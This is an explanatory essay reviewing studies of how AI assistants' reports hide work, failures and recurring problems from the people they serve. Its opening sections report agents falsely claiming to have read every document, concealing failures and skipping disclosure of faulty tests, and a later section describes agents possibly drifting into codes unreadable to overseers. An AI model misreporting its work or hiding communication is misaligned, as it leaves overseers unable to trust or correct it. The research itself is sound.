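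Some of the claims were far from the truth. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Others misled more subtly. One agent correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 parts of a program, but it had never opened 85 of them. An agent running Claude Opus 5 did disclose that it had left 113 proofs unread, calling this "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

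Agents that admitted gaps in their review missed the most defects, so an honest report does not prove that the review was thorough. But their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest, while a reader who believes the agent read everything has no reason to check its work.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether it would help to require agents to hand parts of the work to other agents they started themselves. Across six models, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but misleading reviews fell from 46% of runs to about 31% because many more agents finished the job.

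The researchers made the tasks long and demanding, partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones. The 67.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about how an assistant would report on a small job, such as reading three emails. But one of the tasks resembled office work. The agent had to write a planning brief based on a software team's backlog of 519 documents. An agent running Grok-4.6 opened 106 of them and claimed to have read all 519. It found the planted scheduling conflict but missed a nightly backup that had been failing for weeks while reporting success.

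### Are reports getting more honest?

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even though episodes of all kinds became less common per developer message.

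Misreporting could have made up a growing share of a shrinking total without agents misreporting more often, because faulty code became a smaller part of the problem over the same period. The growth was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked at code-editor agents and command-line agents separately.

The larger limitation is that their method counts only problems developers noticed and complained about in the conversation. It misses cases where a developer believed a false report or quietly corrected the code by hand. It also misses successful repairs, because nobody complains about work that went well. In Yang and colleagues' sample, by contrast, researchers checked each report against the records whether or not anyone had objected.

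These studies are also not fully independent. About 5,800 of Tang and colleagues' sessions come from SWE-chat, the collection that the other two studies of real sessions used, and Yang and colleagues drew their 339 admitted claims from Tang's list of episodes. The developers in SWE-chat agreed to publish their logs between January and April 2026, so the agents they used are now several generations old.

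In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) tested 44 model versions on 60 small programming exercises each. In every exercise, one of five automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, so a program that followed the instructions could not pass all five. An average of the rates they list shows that models released before July 2026 told the user about the contradiction in 26% of their reports, and models released since then did so in 58%. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers searched for keywords and missed some disclosures.

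The newer models differ widely. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the faulty test in all 60 exercises, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in the same month, never did. Good behaviour on one task also doesn't guarantee it on another, and an agent that reliably mentions a broken test it runs into may say nothing about files it never opened. Opus 5 also had the best record in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, but it misled the reader in 59% of its incomplete reviews.

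### What a report can safely leave out

Most of what agents leave out doesn't matter. In the ten-action example, the assistant could add a claim for each of the six emails and calendar entries it read. Omission would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, but the manager would learn nothing useful. The one fact that would lead her to move the meeting permanently is that the supplier had been late for the fifth week running. Adding that fact would leave omission at 0.8, because the supplier's lateness isn't one of the assistant's actions.

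An omission matters if the missing fact would change what the reader does next, which depends on the reader as well as the work. The manager needs to know about the repeated delay, while the client may need to know only that the delivery is coming.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closest to measuring how much of an agent's work appears in its report. They had agents work on 37 real software problems in four steps: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risk. They then generated 4,799 questions about what had happened, such as what had failed and what remained uncertain. A language model answered 52.0% correctly when it had read only the agents' reports and 92.7% when it had the full record. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, so the information was available to them when they wrote their reports.

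The gap remained even when the agents succeeded. For 30 problems that the agents had verifiably fixed, a reader of the reports could answer 57.1% of the questions at the end, compared with 91.9% for a reader with the full record.

Two of their cases show the difference between harmless brevity and an omission that matters. In the first, an agent set out to compare its repaired program with the original. It backed up its changes and restored the old files, but its command crashed before any tests ran. The agent put its changes back, corrected the command and completed the comparison. It reported the results without mentioning the crash. The omission was probably harmless, because the agent had caused the problem and fixed it completely, leaving nothing for anyone else to do.

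In the second case, an agent working on Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, found a risk in its own change. On sites with certain customised user accounts, someone who changed their password and then used another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent didn't explain this in its reports, even though its last instruction was to assess the remaining risk. A developer would want to know about the problem before releasing the change, but probably wouldn't think to ask.

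Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of omission across their whole sample by having two language models judge which of 200 questions a supervisor would need answered. On the 125 that both models considered relevant, the reader of the reports scored 55.3%, while the reader of the full record scored 91.4%. The gap was almost as large for important facts as for facts in general. This result would be stronger if people who supervise agents had judged the questions.

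Limited space explains only part of the gap. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, readers answered about eight percentage points more of the questions. Human annotators found that more than half of the missing information concerned things the reports had mentioned in too little detail. For example, a report that said "I followed up with the supplier" would mention the reminders but give the manager no reason to change anything.

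### Repairs that no study counts

None of these studies counts successful workarounds that an agent left out of its report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's omission figure includes them but does not separate them from thousands of routine actions, such as opening files. Yang and colleagues looked for false claims, and Smyth and colleagues looked for unfinished work. Ozer and colleagues' exercises contained a fault that the user could have removed but the agent could not honestly work around, so an agent that passed every test had broken the rules.

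Xu and colleagues' crashed comparison comes closest to an unreported repair, because the agent recovered and the reports contained only the result. But the crash was caused by a mistake in the agent's own command, which the agent corrected, whereas the cause in the supplier's case remains and the manager could remove it. Xu and colleagues do not give a separate figure for cases like the supplier's.

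In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), Sahoo and colleagues found that 10.7% of the successful coding runs they examined had followed a poor process, such as retrying blindly or skipping checks. This suggests that a successful result can hide substantial problems. But the figure covers how the agents worked, not what they reported.

### From code to calendars

In coding studies, agents built on the same models that power office assistants write short reports, sometimes claim work they haven't done, and leave out facts they could supply if asked. They do this on ordinary tasks, without anyone pressing them to lie. They probably behave similarly when the task is to arrange a delivery.

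The rates may not carry over to coordination work. A coding agent's work ends in a program that the developer can run, so the developer has a fair chance of discovering a false claim, as happened when the user restarted the server. A manager has no equivalent test for a week of coordination. She can check that the meeting is in the calendar, but that doesn't show her whether it needed to move.

The trace is also a less complete record of office work than of coding. Almost everything a coding agent deals with is in the files and commands that its software logs. The building firm's assistant deals with people, and its log would show two reminders going out but not the burden they put on the clerk who had to answer them. The reason the supplier confirms late might not be in the log either, so even a report that covered every logged action could leave it out.

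Better evidence would have to come from office work, and there is little of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for recordings of other kinds of work, but one collection they considered contained the actions on the screen and nothing the agent had written. *Trilemma* (2026) describes tests in a fictional company with employees, Slack messages and calendars, so realistic office experiments are possible. But those tests were designed to make honesty conflict with confidentiality and with finishing the task. An assistant that reschedules a meeting faces no such conflict and may simply not think the delay worth mentioning.

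Finally, all of these studies require a report to examine. A coding agent normally writes one when it finishes, but one of OpenAI's Dots may write nothing after a successful repair. Omission would then be 1, the highest possible value. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate omission only for sessions with a report, so this case would be missing from their data.

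## What is lost when assistants arrange schedules and carry messages?

If the manager at the building firm had no assistant, she would find out about the late supplier without a report. She would have to chase the confirmations and move the Tuesday meeting herself, and after a few weeks she would probably be annoyed enough to ask why. People learn a lot about their colleagues and suppliers from the trouble of dealing with them. An assistant that saves them this trouble can also keep them from learning these things, and it may change the meaning of messages it passes on.

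### What a moved meeting used to tell people

Three hypothetical cases at the building firm show what can drop out of sight.

| What is going on | What the manager notices if she arranges things herself | What she sees if her assistant does it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is late every week | She writes reminders every Monday | A confirmation on Wednesday |
| The site engineer has too much work | He turns down four times in a row | A meeting with him next Friday |
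| The client hasn't chosen the windows | She has postponed the design meeting three times for the same reason | One design meeting, next week |

Everything in the last column is true, but it gives no hint of the problems in the first.

The signals in the middle column are far from perfect. The engineer may be on holiday, and a busy manager can postpone a meeting three times without wondering why. The assistant could probably count the postponements more reliably than she can. But she used to get this information without asking, and now she has to look for it or have the assistant tell her.

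### From Calendar.help to agents that negotiate

*Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes an early scheduling assistant that Microsoft researchers tested with real users. To arrange a meeting, a user copied an email to "Cal". Cal offered the other people some times and sent up to two reminders if they didn't answer. Software did the simplest steps, and paid workers did the rest. In the largest trial, in 2016, 178 people at a technology company gave Cal 1,894 requests, of which 1,626 led to a meeting. Cal sent and received 15,659 emails, about eight per request.

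By design, each person saw only "a small slice of the total communication". This spared people a lot of email. One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes per meeting, and some said that chasing people who didn't reply had been the worst part of scheduling.

The emails that organisers no longer saw contained evidence of why meetings were hard to arrange. An expert worker had to step in on 61% of requests, for reasons that included no proposed time suiting everyone (27%) and somebody not answering (26%). The researchers used this record to find steps they could automate, so it was mainly the designers who learned from it, about their software, and the organisers learned little about their colleagues.

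The workers weren't well placed to spot patterns either. An expert worker could read all the messages about one meeting, but then took the next task from a queue. They could see that a supplier had needed two reminders, but probably not that the same thing had happened the week before. Still, workers sometimes noticed things outside the task. While arranging a meeting, Cal told one user about a typo in her email signature. Cranshaw and colleagues worried that automating too quickly could lose benefits like this.

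Research on newer tools has also focused on whether they make scheduling easier or better. In a controlled experiment, *Togedule* (2025) found that a scheduling tool based on language models reduced attendees' mental effort and helped organisers make faster and better decisions. *PEARL* (2026) tests how well assistants resolve calendar conflicts, but its model of people's preferences leaves out fatigue, stress and relationships between colleagues. An assistant could therefore do well on the test by filling every gap in an exhausted engineer's calendar.

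No published field study appears to have tracked over time whether people take longer to notice recurring problems when an assistant keeps fixing them. The losses in the table are therefore inferences from how these assistants work and from the hospital studies, in which successful workarounds left the causes of the problems in place.

Agents can now also negotiate with other people's agents. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had OpenClaw agents schedule meetings for an invented professor, her students and her teaching assistants. When several students wanted individual meetings, the professor's agent typically gave slots to whoever asked first and turned later students away instead of moving earlier bookings. A professor who heard only about the booked meetings wouldn't know that her agent had turned students away, or that it could have made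 room for them.

Some agents scheduling group meetings booked the teaching assistants for different times. In one configuration with seven teaching assistants, every run failed when the professor's agent handled each conversation separately, while nine out of ten succeeded when it could see all its conversations together. In other runs, a student's agent mistook an existing meeting with an adviser for the new one and changed it. People would discover these failures when they turned up at the wrong time.

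Another experiment shows how a scheduling problem can come from a decision nobody has made. The researchers told one teaching assistant's agent to keep making excuses. Nobody had said how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. With one set of models, the professor's agent often booked the meeting and then cancelled it, while with another it often left the meeting unbooked as it waited for the professor to decide. In the successful runs, it booked a time within the requested week and then asked the professor whether to postpone, so she got her meeting and learned that there was a decision only she could make.

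### How messages change on the way

Software was changing the tone of messages well before agents could book meetings. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) summarises a 2020 experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which AI-suggested replies changed how people wrote to each other and made them trust each other more. This may be because the suggestions contained more positive emotional language. Such suggestions can make a conversation more pleasant, but they also make friendly wording weaker evidence of how the sender feels.

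People can also read meaning into an assistant's tone that nobody intended. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, a personal agent that took part in a group chat with its builder's friends. One friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted warmly enough to a photo of her baby. Liv also had access to its builder's calendar and private commitments, so it might hint at things the builder hadn't meant to share.

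The most detailed measurements of what gets lost come from *Lost Before Translation* (2026), in which Ghafouri and Ferrara played the telephone game with AI agents. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent, which received the same instruction. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text.

One text was an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived, while the article shrank from 195 words to about 50. The city's name always survived, but most quotations, percentages and hedges were lost. About half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one retelling. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

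A second test used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain. Their assertiveness initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, but after 100 steps they were all near 4.4. If the same thing happened to messages at the building firm, the manager would find it harder to tell "we might manage Thursday" from "we definitely can't do Thursday", a difference he or she needs to know when planning the work.

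Emotion faded too, especially morally charged negative emotion. Compared with people who read the originals, people who read the final versions found the text more polished and credible, but they remembered fewer facts and saw less balance between viewpoints. Readers may therefore have little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Although a message between two colleagues won't pass through 100 agents, about two-thirds of the article's details were gone within 20 steps. Some loss is unavoidable in a short summary, but all the chains used the same model and instruction, so an assistant told to preserve every caveat might do much better.

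It is less clear whether bad news is lost more often than good news. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't compare the two. Two of the three claims they tracked in the library article were objections or concerns, and claims disappeared as quickly as hedges, but that is too little evidence to support a conclusion. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that when language models combine opinions about someone's reputation, they give praise too much weight compared with criticism. The evidence about agents' own failures is more direct. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with planted obstacles and found that agents of every kind sometimes hid failures from the user.

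### When a requirement becomes a remark

A message can keep all its facts but no longer make clear that a requirement is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a vendor summary that a company must not send out before a security review. One agent notices that the approval is missing. The note to the next agent mentions this but calls the approval a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. That agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

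The researchers tested this in 1,296 runs with invented office tasks. In every run, one agent correctly identified something that had to happen before the work could go ahead. The model then wrote a note in one of several styles, and another agent read the note, but not the full rules, and chose an action. The table includes some results from a smaller comparison of ways to shorten the note.

| How the note passed on the requirement | Runs | Requirement weakened or lost | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
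|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 48 | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 48 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 48 | 100% | 54.2% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several simulated steps | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |

These rates don't show how often office assistants make this mistake. Sun and colleagues designed most of the note styles to make the requirement easier to disregard, and they told the next agent to treat the note as authoritative and mere caveats as optional. But the experiment shows that the wording of a note can undo a correct judgement, even when the note still mentions the problem.

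The researchers then tried two remedies on a set of damaged notes that had led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs. Restoring the full requirement cut that rate to zero. Telling the next agent to check for authorisation cut it to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the notes were still damaged. The second remedy works like an unreported repair, because the outcome is fine and nobody has a reason to correct the note. Another agent may later rely on the note without checking for authorisation.

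Sometimes the format has no place to record doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may be weighing several possibilities when the next step in the software accepts only one answer. Suppose the supplier writes that the beams will probably come on Thursday if the lorry is repaired in time. The assistant enters "Delivery, Thursday" in the calendar. A second agent sees the entry and books a crane. Neither agent has lied, but the crane booking now depends on a repair that nobody at the firm is thinking about.

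### Records that outlive their meaning

An accurate record can also mislead people if the work around it changes. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied this in two research teams and their own group at Microsoft Research in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*. They say teams need "coordination continuity", meaning that people and agents keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes.

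Their own group kept its goals, plans and meeting transcripts in a shared store that both people and agents could read. The agents consulted the written goals first, but these often weren't updated when people changed their ideas during meetings or while working. With 186 transcripts in the store, it was also hard to tell which information an agent was relying on.

The second team, which worked on machine learning, relied mostly on its regular meetings to clear up misunderstandings. Between meetings, people could believe they shared a goal while understanding it slightly differently. Members said agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could follow.

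Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts apart and has to rebuild. Drift matters most when somebody is about to act on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo. Suppose the manager at the building firm moves her planning meeting to Thursdays but doesn't change the assistant's note that the supplier must confirm by Monday. The assistant might keep reminding the clerk about a deadline that no longer matters.

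The third team, a group of scientists, found a simple way to expose such differences. Before starting an analysis, they had an agent ask them questions one at a time. Three members gave three different answers to one question. The team reached a shared understanding in the discussion that followed, but the agent's records didn't always include the reasons for their decisions.

These small studies show how understanding can drift in teams that use agents, but not how often it happens or how much of it the agents cause. Lindley and colleagues also haven't tested whether their framework helps teams avoid problems.

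The scientists' questions fit a distinction that Larsen-Ledet (2026) draws in *Generative AI at Work* between two kinds of explaining people do when they use AI. "Mundane articulation" supplies background that a colleague would already know, for example that a researcher asking for help with an article means an academic article. "Productive articulation" helps people work out what they want, as when someone explains a problem to a colleague and finds the answer before the colleague replies. Larsen-Ledet wants AI to need less mundane articulation so that people can concentrate on the productive kind.

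It is hard to tell which is which, and Larsen-Ledet leaves that question open. An assistant that never asks the manager why she needs the confirmation by Monday spares her a dull question, but answering it might have made her realise that she could just as well hold the meeting on Thursday.

### When a go-between helps people understand each other

Direct contact doesn't give everyone the same information. A Deaf designer may miss spoken criticism in a meeting, and a blind colleague may have to ask someone else what has changed on a shared screen. Xiao and Holloway (2026), in *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating*, argue that AI could let such colleagues get this information on their own through captions, descriptions and structured summaries. They could then say which decision they wanted to revisit instead of asking what they missed.

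AI could also take on some of the coordination that often falls to disabled people and those who work with them. In a team where one member has chronic fatigue, for example, it could track how much energy people have when the team divides up tasks. If done well, this would make overload more visible, whereas an ordinary scheduling assistant may hide it. Xiao and Holloway haven't yet tested their proposals with users, but they build on research into how disabled people already work with others.

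A go-between can also protect people who disagree with their superiors. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied a system in which an AI rewrote a dissenting member's point and posted it as its own. The group could hear the objection without knowing who had raised it, but this meant nobody could ask that person for details or give them credit.

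### Conversations between agents that people can't follow

If agents increasingly deal with one another, people may become unable to read their messages. Reid and colleagues, whose framework the Australian government commissioned, call this "legibility collapse". Agents that work together repeatedly might gradually replace ordinary language with abbreviations and codes that they process more efficiently. This could happen without any intent to hide information, and on the open internet nobody would be responsible for keeping the messages readable.

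Reid and colleagues present this as a risk for agents that operate for long periods among other organisations' agents, not as something already common in offices. In Chugh and colleagues' experiments, the agents wrote ordinary English but sent far too many messages. Two agents using GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 162 messages when arranging a meeting between a professor and one student, because they kept thanking each other and acknowledging each other's acknowledgements after they had booked it. A person could understand any one of these messages but would be unlikely to read them all, and could easily miss an important one.

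Reid and colleagues suggest requiring agents to attach a readable explanation to whatever they pass on, but warn that the explanation may not match the agent's actual reasoning. For example, the supplier's agent might send a code that means "late again, same cause" but attach an explanation for the manager that reads "delivery confirmed for Thursday", which would give her no reason to move her meeting.

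## Who comes to depend on repairs that nobody sees?

If the building firm's assistant stopped working tomorrow, the manager would notice some gaps straight away. She knows it books her site visits, so she could book them herself or ask a colleague. But she doesn't know it postpones her planning meeting every week because the supplier sends its delivery dates late. Nobody would postpone the next one, so she would hold it on Tuesday without them.

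She knows she relies on the assistant for the site visits, just as people know they rely on lifts or payroll software, so she can arrange a substitute. With the planning meeting, she has a hidden dependence, meaning she relies on a repair she doesn't know about. She can't arrange a substitute for it, and she might even end it by accident, for example by telling the assistant to stop moving meetings.

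A repair can be hidden from one person and familiar to another. A foreman at the firm, for example, might know exactly why the meeting keeps moving. Some organisations also rely on workers who quietly make up for an AI system's failures, and the managers who chose the system may not know how much of its success is due to those workers.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

To take over from her assistant, the manager would need to know how to do the work, whom to call and what the assistant has already arranged. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that spending their time overseeing makes people lose the abilities they need to step in.

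They argue that people who hand a task to an agent get less practice looking for evidence and questioning conclusions, and so gradually get worse at judging the agent's work. The agent also produces more than people can read, and it may ask for approval so often that they stop thinking about what they approve. They fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passed its tests. By the time something goes badly wrong, they no longer know the situation well enough to intervene. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators in 1983.

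Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the agents. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate a system. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce more output like that, which overseers would then approve with even less thought. They present this loop as a possibility and haven't measured it.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument that overseeing agents causes the decline is plausible, but much of their evidence comes from related subjects. They cite experiments from 1995 on people monitoring automation, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and a study of doctors. They also cite blog posts and an anonymous complaint on Reddit. One study that does concern agents found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would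 do, but those developers might have done the same on their first day with agents. To show that overseeing causes the decline, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of supervising agents, and Mitchell and colleagues describe no such test.

They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. The building firm's assistant moves meetings without requesting approval, so the manager is unlikely to tire of approving things, but she also gets no practice at following its plans.

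### What happened to doctors who used AI

The most direct measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, looked for evidence that doctors who get used to AI perform worse without it, and found only one study that tested this directly. In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for detecting growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

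The doctors still did some colonoscopies without the software. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived. For each group, they calculated the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Unassisted colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
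| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the patients were not randomly assigned, so those examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or detection may vary with the season.

AI may affect beginners differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. They looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain much of the gap.

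The evidence on programmers is mixed too. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 GitHub users that used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to see how programmers worked without it. Experienced developers' output didn't change overall, though they became slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had been out for only about four months, which left little time for anyone's skills to fade.

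The colonoscopy result probably applies only partly to coordination. Spotting a growth is a visual skill that doctors use many times a week, and a doctor who is out of practice can still see the whole bowel. Writing a reminder takes little skill, and the manager is unlikely to forget how. But she doesn't know the current arrangements, which aren't in front of her and can change in a day.

The manager may lose her contacts more slowly. If the assistant has written to the supplier's clerk for a year, she may not know the clerk's name, and the clerk has no particular reason to do her a favour. The secretaries Star and Strauss described had built up favours by chatting with people, which the assistant doesn't do for her. No study seems to have measured whether managers lose contacts this way.

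### What outages reveal

When a service fails, people find out which of their tasks depended on it. In November 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* dates the first reports to 6.23 a.m. Pacific time. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, all three were back less than four hours later. The outages also affected Codex, Claude Code, Anthropic's office agent Cowork, and the API that connects other companies' software to Claude.

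AI services fail fairly often. Ookla, a company that tracks online services, counted 51 days of serious disruption to AI services in early 2026, 39 of them affecting Claude, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla*. People reported trouble with Microsoft's Copilot mostly on weekdays, which suggests that they depend on it at work.

These figures are good evidence of ordinary reliance, because someone who reports an outage has tried to use the service and knows it is down, but they are poor evidence of hidden dependence. If the building firm's assistant stops for three hours, nobody is waiting for its reminder to the clerk, and a reminder at two o'clock works about as well as one at eleven. The manager could go through dozens of short outages without learning about the supplier.

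Some employees rely on AI tools without their employer's knowledge, so the employer can hardly prepare for an outage. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It*, written after an earlier outage that it puts at 34 hours, notes that many employees use free versions of AI tools even where company policy forbids it. When the tools fail, these employees look for their own workarounds, and an attacker could exploit this by offering them fake access to ChatGPT.

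The operator of the OpenClaw assistant learned how heavily the daily jobs relied on a backup provider only when the provider's free allowance ran out and the evening digest failed. This is a small case, but probably the clearest one of an outage exposing a hidden dependence.

### The people who cover for the machines

People also do much of the repair work around AI, fixing what the software gets wrong. *Patchwork*, a study based on observation and interviews at two American waste-work sites, introduced the term "patchwork" for this labour, which fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does.

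One site in *Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) was an airport that took on four self-driving floor cleaners with ultraviolet lamps during the pandemic. The manufacturer lent them free in exchange for a place to test them. Kang and Fox observed the airport for 20 months, interviewed managers and engineers, held workshops with 16 janitors and accompanied two workers on their shifts. The robots often stopped or jerked back and forth when passengers came close, and they spilled water when they stopped. Janitors had to leave their rounds to deal with them, and one complained that this added ten minutes to the routine.

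Some staff went further, emptying a robot's water tank and removing its scrubbers so that it could get around the building without breaking down again. The robot still disinfected the floor with its lamp, but it no longer cleaned it. A passenger, or an administrator looking at a map of the robot's route, would have seen a robot working better than before. The repair therefore hid both the fault and the fact that the robot had stopped doing half its job.

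But the janitors did radio their supervisors about the failures, and the shift managers knew a great deal. Even so, the manager with the most training on the robots had received none in five of the 14 maintenance tasks on his checklist, and he was unsure when the manufacturer had dealt with a fault that cleaning staff had reported. The main gap in knowledge was among the administrators, who spoke of robots "augmenting" the night shift's cleaning and insisted on running them by day, when the crowds caused the most trouble. The marketing team said the airport hoped to become a leader in aviation by trying out new technology, and to show passengers that it was safe to travel. Administrators may therefore have had little reason to look for problems.

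The other site was a recycling plant in the American South, where robots pick items off a conveyor belt. Workers clean the waste before it reaches the machines and remove what the machines have missed. Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) report that the plant runs an average of one extra day a month to make up for time lost to machine problems. This reliance is expensive but ordinary, because the extra day is in the schedule, where managers can count it and decide whether the machines are worth having. Ten minutes of mopping in a janitor's morning, by contrast, is not scheduled separately.

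Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) suggests that designers underestimate such work because they assume badly paid jobs are simple. They then build machines that can't handle the real difficulties of those jobs. Workers handle these difficulties instead, which helps the machines look capable. If the next designer judges a job by how well the machine seems to do it, they can make the same mistake.

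### When the software works as intended

Workers may have to cover for an AI system even when nothing has broken. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean minibus service whose software groups passengers and chooses the route. A detour to collect someone else may be efficient overall, but the passenger already on board sees only that she will be late.

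The drivers handled this in four ways. They watched passengers in the mirror for signs of annoyance, apologised for delays they hadn't caused, and invented reasons for decisions the software hadn't explained to them. They also changed how they carried out the decisions, for instance by taking a shortcut or letting someone out near a stop instead of at it. One driver admitted to speeding to make up for lost time.

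Speeding is dangerous, and it also hides errors in the software's time estimates. If the software allows 20 minutes for a journey that takes 24 at a legal speed, and the driver does it in 20, the estimate looks correct. The software's designers have no reason to allow more time, so the next driver must also choose between speeding and arriving late. Sohn and colleagues argue more generally that drivers' unseen repairs prevent the service from learning where its decisions disappoint passengers. The records may show that a driver left the route but not why, so a driver who was trying to help can appear disobedient.

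Sohn and colleagues' evidence comes only from interviews with the drivers, held within two years of the service's launch in 2021. The researchers didn't compare the drivers' accounts with the company's records, so the claim that the work leaves no trace there is plausible but unchecked. The study also doesn't show how often drivers speed.

Office workers also cover for AI. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a university project, using one researcher's own field notes and emails. The project aimed to let staff without technical training ask Microsoft Copilot questions about a staff development fund. But the payment log would have reached more than 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, too many for Copilot to process at once. The researcher privately wrote a program that condensed the log into short reports, and Copilot answered from those.

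Staff who used the result would see Copilot answering questions about the fund, but not that it had never read the log or that its answers depended on a program outside the university's official systems. As Lee and colleagues note, a project meant to make staff less dependent on technical experts had made them dependent on one. If that expert left and the log's format changed, the reports might stop, or they might keep appearing with some payments missing.

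This is one person's account, and it describes a dispute with managers without giving their side. It can't show how common such programs are, but it shows how a successful workaround can mislead whoever decides on the next project. The university could reasonably conclude that Copilot handles large logs well.

### Switching the assistant off on purpose

An outage comes at a random time and usually ends within hours. People can learn more from a trial withdrawal, in which they deliberately stop using an assistant for a while, if they first write down what they expect to go wrong. The building firm's manager could make such a list, stop the assistant for a few weeks and compare the list with what happens.

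| What happens without the assistant | What the manager expected | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody books the site visits | She expected this and asked a colleague to do it | She relied on the assistant and knew it |
| The Tuesday meeting starts without delivery dates | A normal meeting | She depended on a repair she didn't know about |
| The client gets no weekly update and doesn't ask for one | Complaints from the client | She relied on the assistant less than she thought |

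The supplier would probably confirm on Wednesday as usual, because it settles its schedule on Tuesday afternoons. Anyone who knew about the assistant's reminders would then see that they had never made a difference, and that only postponing the meeting had.

The list also helps to separate hidden dependence from lost skill. If the manager knows that she must rearrange a delivery but takes all morning to do it, she may be out of practice. But practice won't help her if she doesn't know that the delivery needs rearranging.

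*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten heavy users of language models in South Korea went without them for four working days. Six were students, and the others included a developer and an English teacher. Together they wrote 200 diary entries.

The users all knew they relied on the models, but not how much. Without them, many tasks took longer than expected, and one user, a teacher, had to rearrange her schedule or work late. Several realised they had handed over core tasks of their profession. They also found it awkward to ask other people for help. One feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. But some of those who did ask found people more helpful than the models.

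All ten participants said that using the models had held back their skills. Oh and colleagues still interpret the difficulties as signs that people had adapted their work to a tool, not that their abilities had declined. The study can't show whether this is right, because nobody tested the participants before they started using the models. It may also understate their dependence. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

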